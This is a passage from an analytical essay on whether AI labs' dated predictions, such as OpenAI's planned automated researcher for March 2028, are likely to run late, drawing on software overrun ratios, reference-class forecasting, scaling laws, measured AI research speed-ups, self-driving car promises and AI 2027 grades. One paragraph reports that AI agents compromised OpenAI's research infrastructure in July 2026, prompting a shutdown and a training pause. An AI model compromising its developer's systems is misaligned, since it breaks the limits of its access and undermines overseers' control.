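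Scoring predictions before their dates arrive creates a bias in the opposite direction. Labs have made many of their most important predictions recently, for dates still in the future, and these can be scored now only if they come true early or the lab gives up on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs made ten predictions in late 2025, all for the end of 2028. Two come true in late 2026, one on time, and seven in 2030 or later. Someone who checks in December 2026 sees only the two early ones, with ratios of about 0.3, and concludes that labs are far too cautious. OpenAI's forecast of significant discoveries is in the table because it came true early, while its date for the automated researcher cannot yet be scored.

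To avoid both problems, someone would have to record every dated statement from a fixed list of labs when it was made, along with the completion criterion and any probability the speaker gave. Outsiders would later decide whether the criterion had been met. The sample would include abandoned projects, as well as predictions that were still open, each listed with the time elapsed so far. A commenter on Taylor's review suggested automating part of this with a program that gathers predictions from about 100 prominent people in AI and records whether they erred by being too fast or too slow.

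In January 2026 Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. If that also proves too early, his two misses will not be independent, because he made both forecasts from much the same view of AI's progress. The same applies to Musk's yearly predictions.

The sample would also have to be much larger. If half of all labs' dates are missed, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for the share missed is

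±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

where n is the number of independent predictions. With seven, the margin is about 37 percentage points either way, so even a perfectly random sample of that size could not distinguish labs that usually meet their dates from labs that usually miss them. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 predictions.

The argument's third premise, that labs' dates are the same kind of estimate as software schedules, therefore holds for only some dates. Applying a software overrun ratio to OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher is reasonable in principle, but applying one to a remark by Musk or Amodei about when AI in general will reach some level is much less so. The known cases also don't show that labs' dates are always too early. A forecast for March 2028 should include some probability that the system arrives early and a separate probability that OpenAI abandons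 the goal.

A forecast should also name the goal precisely, because OpenAI's wording has already changed. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". OpenAI described the researcher as fully automated at the time, but in September 2026 it described one that can work under human supervision. OpenAI could announce the supervised system on time while the fully automated one remained years away, so a forecaster should estimate the two dates separately.

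## Where AI research differs from making a game

A software overrun ratio reflects whatever delayed the business systems and games it was calculated from. If different things delay AI research, adjusting OpenAI's March 2028 target by that ratio could move the date too far or not far enough.

### Progress that developers can predict

No game studio can calculate how good a level will be after another month of work. AI developers can do something similar for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They track it by pretraining loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text it has not seen. As Weng explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. In a simple form of the relationship,

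loss = a × C^−b

where C is computing power, and developers estimate a and b by training small models first. If b were 0.05, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would have 100^−0.05, or about 79 per cent, of the original loss.

A date for reaching a given loss should therefore be more reliable than a software schedule, provided the computers arrive on time. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

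But labs usually promise abilities, such as doing research, and loss is a poor predictor of when a particular ability will appear. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

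Two forecasters could also reach very different dates for the same milestone if they extrapolate different measures of AI capability. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Progress on the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, did not speed up, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

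### Releasing a model that falls short

A game with half its levels missing is hard to sell, but a model that misses its target may still be a useful product. OpenAI, for example, developed Orion as GPT-5 but released it as GPT-4.5.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a test and its developer expects it to gain two points a month, reaching 100 after 20 months. If it gains only 1.6 points a month, it will score 92 on the planned date. The developer can still release it on time, but it will not reach 100 until month 25, an overrun ratio of 1.25.

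This flexibility makes release dates more reliable, but it does not help with a date for reaching a fixed level of ability. It may also tempt a lab to decide afterwards that its target had always been 92.

### Several labs trying at once

Usually only one studio can make a particular game, but several labs are trying to automate AI research. If five labs each have an independent 30 per cent chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that at least one does is

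1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent

The labs' chances are not independent, because they face many of the same scientific problems and compete for the same scarce chips. They could also agree to stop. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki for labs to adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each lab would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

The table shows what shared obstacles do to the result, with invented numbers. Each lab's own chance is 30 per cent in every row.

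| How the labs' chances are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 83% |
| Half the time a shared obstacle cuts each lab's chance to 10%; otherwise it is 50% | 69% |
| Half the time a shared obstacle stops every lab; otherwise each has a 60% chance | 49% |
| All succeed or all fail | 30% |

Labs do not always speed up at the same time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The field as a whole sped up as soon as the first lab did.

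Parallel work by several labs is a good reason to apply a smaller correction to forecasts about the whole field, such as Anthropic's date for powerful AI. It is a much weaker reason to do so for OpenAI's own plan. A rival's success might show OpenAI what works, but otherwise the number of competitors doesn't change OpenAI's 30 per cent chance of meeting its date.

### AI that does part of the research

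An AI model can help to build its successor. Game developers have long used software tools too, but a half-finished game does not help them finish it.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

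OpenAI's agents ran for 24.8 hours per human workday, often several at once. In *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) warns against reading this as three extra researchers for each person. OpenAI has not shown that its research output grew to match. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

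Pretraining loss is closer to a measure of results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the OpenAI figures that Pachocki published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, an improvement that used to take two years takes less than four months.

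The acceleration coincides with heavy use of agents, but it may have a more ordinary cause. Another LessWrong user, gw, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The published figures fit this account. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If gw is right, OpenAI was very late and then caught up, and the recent pace may not last.

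The evidence that AI itself is responsible is stronger at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises what METR found during 11 weeks there in 2026. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

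Nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. Anthropic's progress doubled once, as OpenAI's had a year earlier, so nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted on a large scale later than OpenAI did. A one-off gain like that would make dates in 2028 earlier by less than a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger.

### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

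Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must help researchers for the overall rate of progress to double, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

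research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, doubling research output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers would need a speed-up of about four to nine times, or perhaps ten by now because the easiest improvements get used up first.

The same formula shows how a lab could overestimate its future pace. If AI makes the lab's researchers four times as productive, the lab's methods improve only twice as fast. A planner who divides the remaining time by four will set too early a date, even if the productivity estimate is right.

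AI also makes a date earlier only if the lab did not already count on its help. OpenAI allowed 29 months for its automated researcher. Suppose the pace of research doubles after 11 months, when the intern arrives. If OpenAI had assumed a constant pace, the work would take

11 + 18 ÷ 2 = 20 months

which is an overrun ratio of 0.69. If OpenAI had assumed the doubling and it never came, the work would take

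11 + 18 × 2 = 47 months

a ratio of 1.62. OpenAI scheduled the intern 18 months before the full researcher, so it probably expected some help from the first in building the second.

Outsiders can also underestimate how much AI will help. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

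### What AI can and cannot yet do in research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models are good at choosing experiments. Each of its eight tasks posed an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Every model used the same coding agent. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the human standard.

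The score is the computing time an expert needed to reach a result, divided by the time the model needed to match it. If the expert took 40 hours on one chip and the model took 20, the model scored 2.0. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

Before December 2025, the best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every three months, but improvement in the quality of their final results has not accelerated, with quality still doubling about every 14.6 months. If both trends continued for the 17 months from October 2026 to March 2028, efficiency would rise about 50-fold, while final scores would slightly more than double. A lab can therefore expect models to help much more with finishing its existing experiments sooner than with achieving unprecedented results.

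Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They found no major component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions or in any of the human experts' submissions. This shows that neither group needed invention to do well on the test, but not that people are more inventive than the models.

The tasks were also easier to check than much real research. In four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so models had to judge their own progress. This roughly halved the efficiency of the two models tested, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. In every task, someone else had already chosen the problem, and choosing problems is a large part of what an automated researcher would have to do.

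### METR's trials with software developers

A lab that plans around AI's help needs to know how much AI helps. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 programmers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them faster and afterward thought it had, but they were slower with it.

METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI. METR (2026) estimated that 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

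The true savings were probably larger. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study probably missed many of the people AI helped most. The time spent by developers who ran several agents at once was also hard to measure.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November 2026, avoided the first problem by giving every participant AI. Participants tried to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The result covers only one task and does not show how either group would have done without AI.

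Together, the trials suggest that AI helps much more than it did in early 2025, but they do not show that people have become better at judging how much it helps. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its latest model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If a lab plans on a fourfold speed-up and gets a twofold one, the work takes twice as long as planned.

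### The steps that remain slow

Speeding up most of a process leaves the rest to set the pace, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If AI does 80 per cent of a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the project would go only 5 times as fast.

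Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and other companies have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents increased programmers' productivity more than they increased the firms' software output. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

AI can ease some bottlenecks itself. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. METR saw nothing at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that a doubling without a bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

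Bottlenecks make distant dates less reliable because early progress is misleading. Kahneman's textbook team extrapolated from two easy chapters. A lab that has automated coding may likewise extrapolate from the part of research that was easiest to automate.

### Ideas, buildings and safety

Some milestones may require an idea that nobody has had yet. Anthropic acknowledges that good research judgement might not come from more data and computing power, in which case progress could stall until there is a new kind of model. It considers this unlikely, because every ability it can measure has so far improved along the same curve. It also argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, and that major new ideas are years apart.

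The second point has some support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. A lab can schedule data collection and filtering more easily than it can schedule a discovery.

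If a milestone does need a new idea, ordinary scheduling breaks down. Suppose such ideas arrive at random, once every four years on average. The chance that one arrives within OpenAI's 29 months is

1 − e^(−29/48) ≈ 45 per cent

If the idea a lab needs could come at any time, with an average wait of four years, then after two years without it the expected wait is still four years. A late software team has at least finished part of its work, but a lab waiting for an idea may be no closer than when it started.

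AI now proposes ideas too, though most are modest. The Decoder describes a METR test in which models tried to improve a public project for training AI quickly. The two best models achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The project's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the ideas were usable in principle, but called most of them parameter tweaking.

Training also takes place in data centres, which are construction projects. Anthropic lists chip production and electricity grid expansion among the possible limits on progress, and faster researchers can do little about either in the short term. A milestone that needs both a research result and a new data centre must wait for whichever comes later. If each has an independent 70 per cent chance of being ready on time, there is a 49 per cent chance that both will be.

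Safety problems can stop AI research, which rarely happens in game development. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. While it improved security and monitoring, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

The two-week pause is less than 2 per cent of the 29 months OpenAI allowed for its automated researcher, so it alone hardly affects the date. OpenAI also moved some work elsewhere. When it restricted its Astra models further in August, their share of computing power fell sharply, but within a week other models had taken up about 85 per cent of that lost share.

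A longer stop is harder to rule out. OpenAI says it will slow or halt development if it cannot make a system safe enough, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Anthropic expects it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Past software schedules include almost no delays of this kind, so a forecaster has to allow for them separately.

### Whether a lab can fall into the restart loop

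3D Realms kept rebuilding *Duke Nukem Forever* because new technology made its work look dated. AI labs also replace their technology often, and they largely abandon the old model when they train a new one from scratch. But they can reuse the data, the code for running experiments and what they have learned. If gw's account of OpenAI's stalled pretraining is correct, two years of research were still useful once the company solved the problem.

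Suppose, in the earlier model of the loop, that a project needs 29 months of work and a new generation of AI arrives every six months. If each switch destroys half the work so far, the team never accumulates more than 12 months' worth, so it never finishes. If each switch destroys only a tenth, the team finishes after about 40 months.

Now suppose each new generation also makes the team 10 per cent faster. The project then takes about 29 months, as planned, because the faster work makes up for what is lost. A new game engine made 3D Realms' game look better but forced the team to rebuild it, whereas a new AI model can do some of the rebuilding.

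A lab also has more freedom than a game studio to stop and release what it has. A milestone such as automating research does not become harder when a rival announces a better model. A lab could still get caught in the loop if it keeps raising its own standard, or if a new approach makes most of its data and tools useless. Frequent new models are therefore a weak warning sign unless each one forces the lab to discard a large share of its earlier research.

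### Whether AI has made the old software record obsolete

Two projects in 2026 took far less time than similar work used to. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude moved it in 11 days.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team one or two years. By that estimate, the rebuild was about 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast as it would once have been.

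Old records would now give badly wrong predictions of how many months a rewrite takes. But the two rewrites provide little evidence about overrun ratios, because these accounts don't give the original schedules. If a team expects a rewrite to take five days and it takes 11, the overrun ratio is 2.2, even if 11 days is impressively fast.

Rewrites are also unusually well suited to AI, because engineers can see from the old program what the new one has to do and can run the same tests on both. Nobody has a working automated researcher to copy. The two rewrites are evidence that restarting a software project now takes little work, which should help ordinary teams avoid what happened to 3D Realms. They are weaker evidence that research on something new will finish on time.

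Rapid change in AI could still shift overrun ratios in either direction. A planner who assumes last year's pace of work will finish early if AI has since doubled it, and one who expects AI to improve faster than it does will finish late. Overrun ratios from past software projects are therefore still a reasonable starting point for a lab's own project, but the forecast should allow for a wider range of outcomes than those projects had, including finishing early.

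## Other records that could serve as the comparison

The argument's fifth premise is that no other class of past projects fits AI labs better than software projects do. Other candidates include earlier AI programmes, long-range predictions about AI, self-driving cars and ambitious research goals in general, and they imply very different corrections to the labs' timelines.

### One project, many classes

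OpenAI's automated researcher is a software project, a research programme and a promise by a company that needs to raise money. Each of these classes has its own record of delay. The probability of an event can change with how someone classifies it, a general problem that Hájek (2007) discusses in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Philosophers usually see this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues that versions of the problem also affect the main rival theories, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief.

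Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. OpenAI then has one chance of being late given that this is a large software project, another given that OpenAI set the date, and no single chance apart from such conditions. These figures can differ without contradicting each other. But Hájek concedes that anyone who has to act on a forecast must still decide which figure to use.

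Reference-class forecasting calls for a class that is both large and similar to the new project, and these aims conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overrun ratios have a standard deviation of 1.0. The average of n projects then has a standard error of

1 ÷ √n

which is 0.05 for 400 software projects and 0.5 for four AI projects. If the four AI projects have an average ratio of 2.0, the usual 95 per cent range is about 1.0 to 3.0. The smaller class is more relevant, but it cannot show whether labs tend to be punctual or to take three times as long as they say.

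*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for a single case. A forecaster with records of several hundred AI projects and their dates could test which way of grouping the projects gave the best predictions, but nobody has such records.

The choice of class also leaves room for wishful thinking. A sceptic can pick *Duke Nukem Forever*, and an enthusiast can pick OpenAI's research intern. Choosing the class before looking up its record and reporting results for several classes both make this harder.

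### What people mean by "the outside view"

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, thinks people should stop using the term "outside view". *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists many things he had heard people call by that name, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class. He worries that people use the good reputation reference-class forecasting has earned to make their hunches seem more credible.

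One of Kokotajlo's examples closely resembles the argument from late software. Someone feels that things generally take longer than people expect, so they double an estimate without looking for data. He calls this bias correction and accepts that it may sometimes work, but the size of the correction comes from intuition, and the person may not have considered biases in the other direction. By his definitions, citing *Duke Nukem Forever* is an analogy, which allows a smaller sample and a weaker similarity than a reference class does.

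Readers of the post gave the best reply. One objected that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to give them up. Another still found the distinction useful, because people sometimes reason from patterns in outcomes and sometimes from mechanisms, and neither is automatically better. The first reader suggested keeping the term but saying more exactly what one means. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his stronger proposal.

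The milder advice is enough here. A critic can dispute the class or the number in "Most surveys of software schedules found an average overrun ratio of about 1.2, so I will use 1.2", whereas "The outside view says OpenAI will be late" gives a critic little to check.

### Earlier AI programmes with a plan and a date

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a two-month study of artificial intelligence by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the proposal as one of five case studies and concludes that experts tend to be overconfident.

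The proposal is hard to score because the overrun ratio could be 1 or about 400, depending on what counts as completion. Two participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, brought a program that proved theorems in logic. That could count as a significant advance, although they had largely developed it before the workshop. A stricter test would be a machine that uses language about as fluently as a person. ChatGPT arguably passed that test when it was released in November 2022, 66 years after the workshop, which is about 400 times the planned length of the study.

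Japan's Fifth Generation project was more like a modern lab's plan. Japan announced it in 1981 as a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, and the main programme ran from 1982 to 1992. It produced working prototypes of computers that ran many logical inferences in parallel. Its planners had also hoped for machines that could hold an ordinary conversation, but the project did not produce them. Cheaper general-purpose computers also made its specialised hardware unattractive.

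The Fifth Generation project, like *Spore*, finished close to its planned date by delivering less, so a survey of schedules might record it as on time. If its goal was fluent conversation, and ChatGPT again counts as success, reaching that goal took about 41 years instead of the planned ten, or 4.1 times as long.

Both programmes resemble a lab's plan in that the researchers who set the goals expected to do the work. But two cases are too few to give a typical ratio. Both programmes also relied on methods very different from today's, and neither had a commercial product to pay for further research. A modern lab that misses a date may be able to use its revenue to continue the work.

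### Long-range predictions of human-level AI

A much larger record covers predictions of when AI will reach human level. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala also wrongly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, a finding that Sarma and colleagues cite. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that there had been a misunderstanding about what the data he coded meant. The analysis therefore gives no reason to think that technical knowledge is useless for forecasting AI.

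The habit of predicting AI in about 20 years does not give a usable overrun ratio either. If AI arrives in year T, a prediction made in year t has a ratio of

(T − t) ÷ 20

Suppose forecasters always predict that human-level AI is 20 years away, and it arrives in 2030. The ratio of actual to predicted time is then 3.5 for a prediction made in 1960, 1.0 for one made in 2010 and 0.5 for one made in 2020. An average of these ratios mostly reflects when people made their predictions. A lab that names a date two years away doesn't follow this pattern, so its errors may be quite different.

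Past over-optimism might still be a reason to discount present forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources to see how strong the pattern was. Some early predictions were clearly too bold. In 1957 Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, a ratio of actual to predicted time of 4.0. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start designing ever better machines in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

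Two other famous examples of hype are weaker than they look. Simon forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he said that people would keep an advantage in some jobs. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine had made up the quotation.

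In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. The median forecast was therefore between 1992 and 2022. If the systems of 2026 meet the standard, which many people would dispute, the ratio for the median is between 1.1 (54 ÷ 50) and 2.7 (54 ÷ 20). Simon's and Good's forecasts were bolder than those of most of their colleagues, and people remember them for that reason.

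Muehlhauser also found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. He thinks the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. If he is right, there was only one clear wave of over-optimism about human-level AI before the recent one. That is a very small sample for concluding that the field always overpromises.

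The surviving predictions are not a fair sample either. Of 65 in one collection, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists, or from a single series of interviews. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

More recent forecasts have tended to give earlier dates. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, according to Sarma and colleagues. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. When experts keep moving their dates earlier, a forecaster who adjusts every AI forecast later can be adjusting in the wrong direction. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating new ones.

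### Self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars are more like today's AI labs. They spent billions of dollars, relied on machine learning, competed with each other and gave dates for systems that their own engineers were building. Several of those dates became well known:

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Driverless taxis opened to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
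| Ford, August 2016 | A driverless vehicle for ride services in 2021 | Ford's partner on the project, Argo AI, closed in 2022 | None |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A commercial driverless taxi service in 2019 | Paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in June 2022; GM stopped funding the service in December 2024 | 2.2 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service, with a human monitor in each car, began in Austin in June 2025 | Above 3.7 |

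Google's ratio depends on counting the Phoenix service as what the company promised in 2012. By the end of 2025, its sister company Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers in five American metropolitan areas, but nobody sold a car that could drive itself anywhere without supervision. If the promise meant such a car, it was still unmet after more than 13 years, and the ratio would be above 2.6.

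These delays show how much work can remain after a system seems nearly finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car makes a serious mistake on one trip in 100 and its engineers halve the error rate every year. To reach one trip in 100,000 they need about ten more years, because

log₂(100,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 10

A passenger who rode in the car at the start of that period would probably have had a perfect trip, and might have expected the car to go on sale the next year.

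AI research tolerates more errors than driving does. A failed experiment rarely hurts anyone, and a lab can use a system that succeeds half the time if people check its work. The record of self-driving cars is therefore less relevant to a supervised AI researcher than to a fully automated one, which would need to notice and correct its own mistakes over long projects.

Averaging these four promises would exaggerate the usual delay, as it would with famous late games. Regulators and accidents also slowed self-driving cars, and little comparable has slowed AI research so far. The cases are better evidence that well-funded AI companies can be very late, or give up, than of how late they usually are.

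### Base rates for ambitious research goals

Kokotajlo's example of a proper use of reference classes is a study of "semi-informative priors" that Tom Davidson published for Open Philanthropy in 2021. Davidson asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew when researchers began working on it and how long they had failed, but nothing about how close they were. He based the starting probability on how often comparable efforts succeed, using four reference classes, including notable mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to develop.

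In the simplest version, each year is one attempt. If p is the chance of success in the first year and n is the number of years that have passed without success, then the chance of success within the next m years is

m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

The longer people have failed, the larger n becomes and the less likely success is in any given year. Davidson's central value for p was about 1 in 300. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop, 64 years had passed by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was

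16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) ≈ 4 per cent

Davidson also tried versions that counted researchers' work or growth in computing power as attempts. Both had increased rapidly, so these versions gave a higher probability of success. His overall estimate for 2036 was about 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent.

Unlike overrun ratios, this method includes the chance that a goal takes centuries or is never achieved. However, it can't show whether a lab's date is biased, because it doesn't use the dates labs give.

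It also gives implausibly low answers once there is strong evidence of progress. For the two years after the end of 2026, the simple version gives

2 ÷ (299 + 70 + 2) ≈ 0.5 per cent

Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to update on other evidence, and much more evidence has appeared since 2021. Some of his reference classes may also be out of date. The old rate at which mathematicians resolved famous conjectures is a poor guide after AI helped prove two of them in less than seven weeks in late 2026.

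### AI 2027 and its grades

Forecasts from 2025 are useful because they concern modern AI and people can already check many of them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might advance until it automated AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since graded its numerical predictions.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The overrun ratio is one divided by the pace, because something that moves at 65 per cent of the expected speed takes longer to cover the same distance:

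1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5

In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence ended around the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029, which is also the date the AI Futures Project gives. The group moved the date to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

The overall figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, so it took about three times as long as predicted, counting from publication in April. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, AI scored 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85.

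Averaging these results requires a choice much like choosing a reference class. When the group weighted every prediction equally, the average pace rose to 75 per cent and the median to 84 per cent. It preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Converting an average pace into a ratio is also approximate. If one measure moves at half the predicted pace and another at the full pace, the average pace is 0.75, which gives a ratio of 1.33. But the ratios for the two measures are 2.0 and 1.0, which average 1.5.

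The grade had improved by August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. Their summary figure of 75 per cent implies a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 1.3. Some of the improvement may have come from their dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, on which AI had been far behind.

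Then one important measure moved ahead of schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report about Anthropic to estimate in November that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. If it took 19 months to reach a level the scenario had placed 24 months away, the ratio is about 0.8. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this a chance of under 4 per cent. The estimate depends on evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret, and it does not regrade the whole scenario.

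The forecasters' own dates changed a lot during the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, while his two co-authors, using versions of the same model, had medians of January 2029 and January 2030.

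A ratio of 1.3 or 1.5 also does not mean the forecasters were overoptimistic by that much. The scenario used the year they considered most likely, and their median dates were somewhat later. Because possible delays are skewed towards long ones, progress could easily fall behind the most likely date even if the forecast was unbiased.

### Where forecasters were too cautious

Before the results for 2025 were known, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast how AI would perform by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results. The last column below divides the actual improvement by the improvement forecasters expected, so a figure above 1.0 means the forecasters were too cautious. Where a new model had raised the score during the survey, the calculation starts from the higher score.

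| Measure | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
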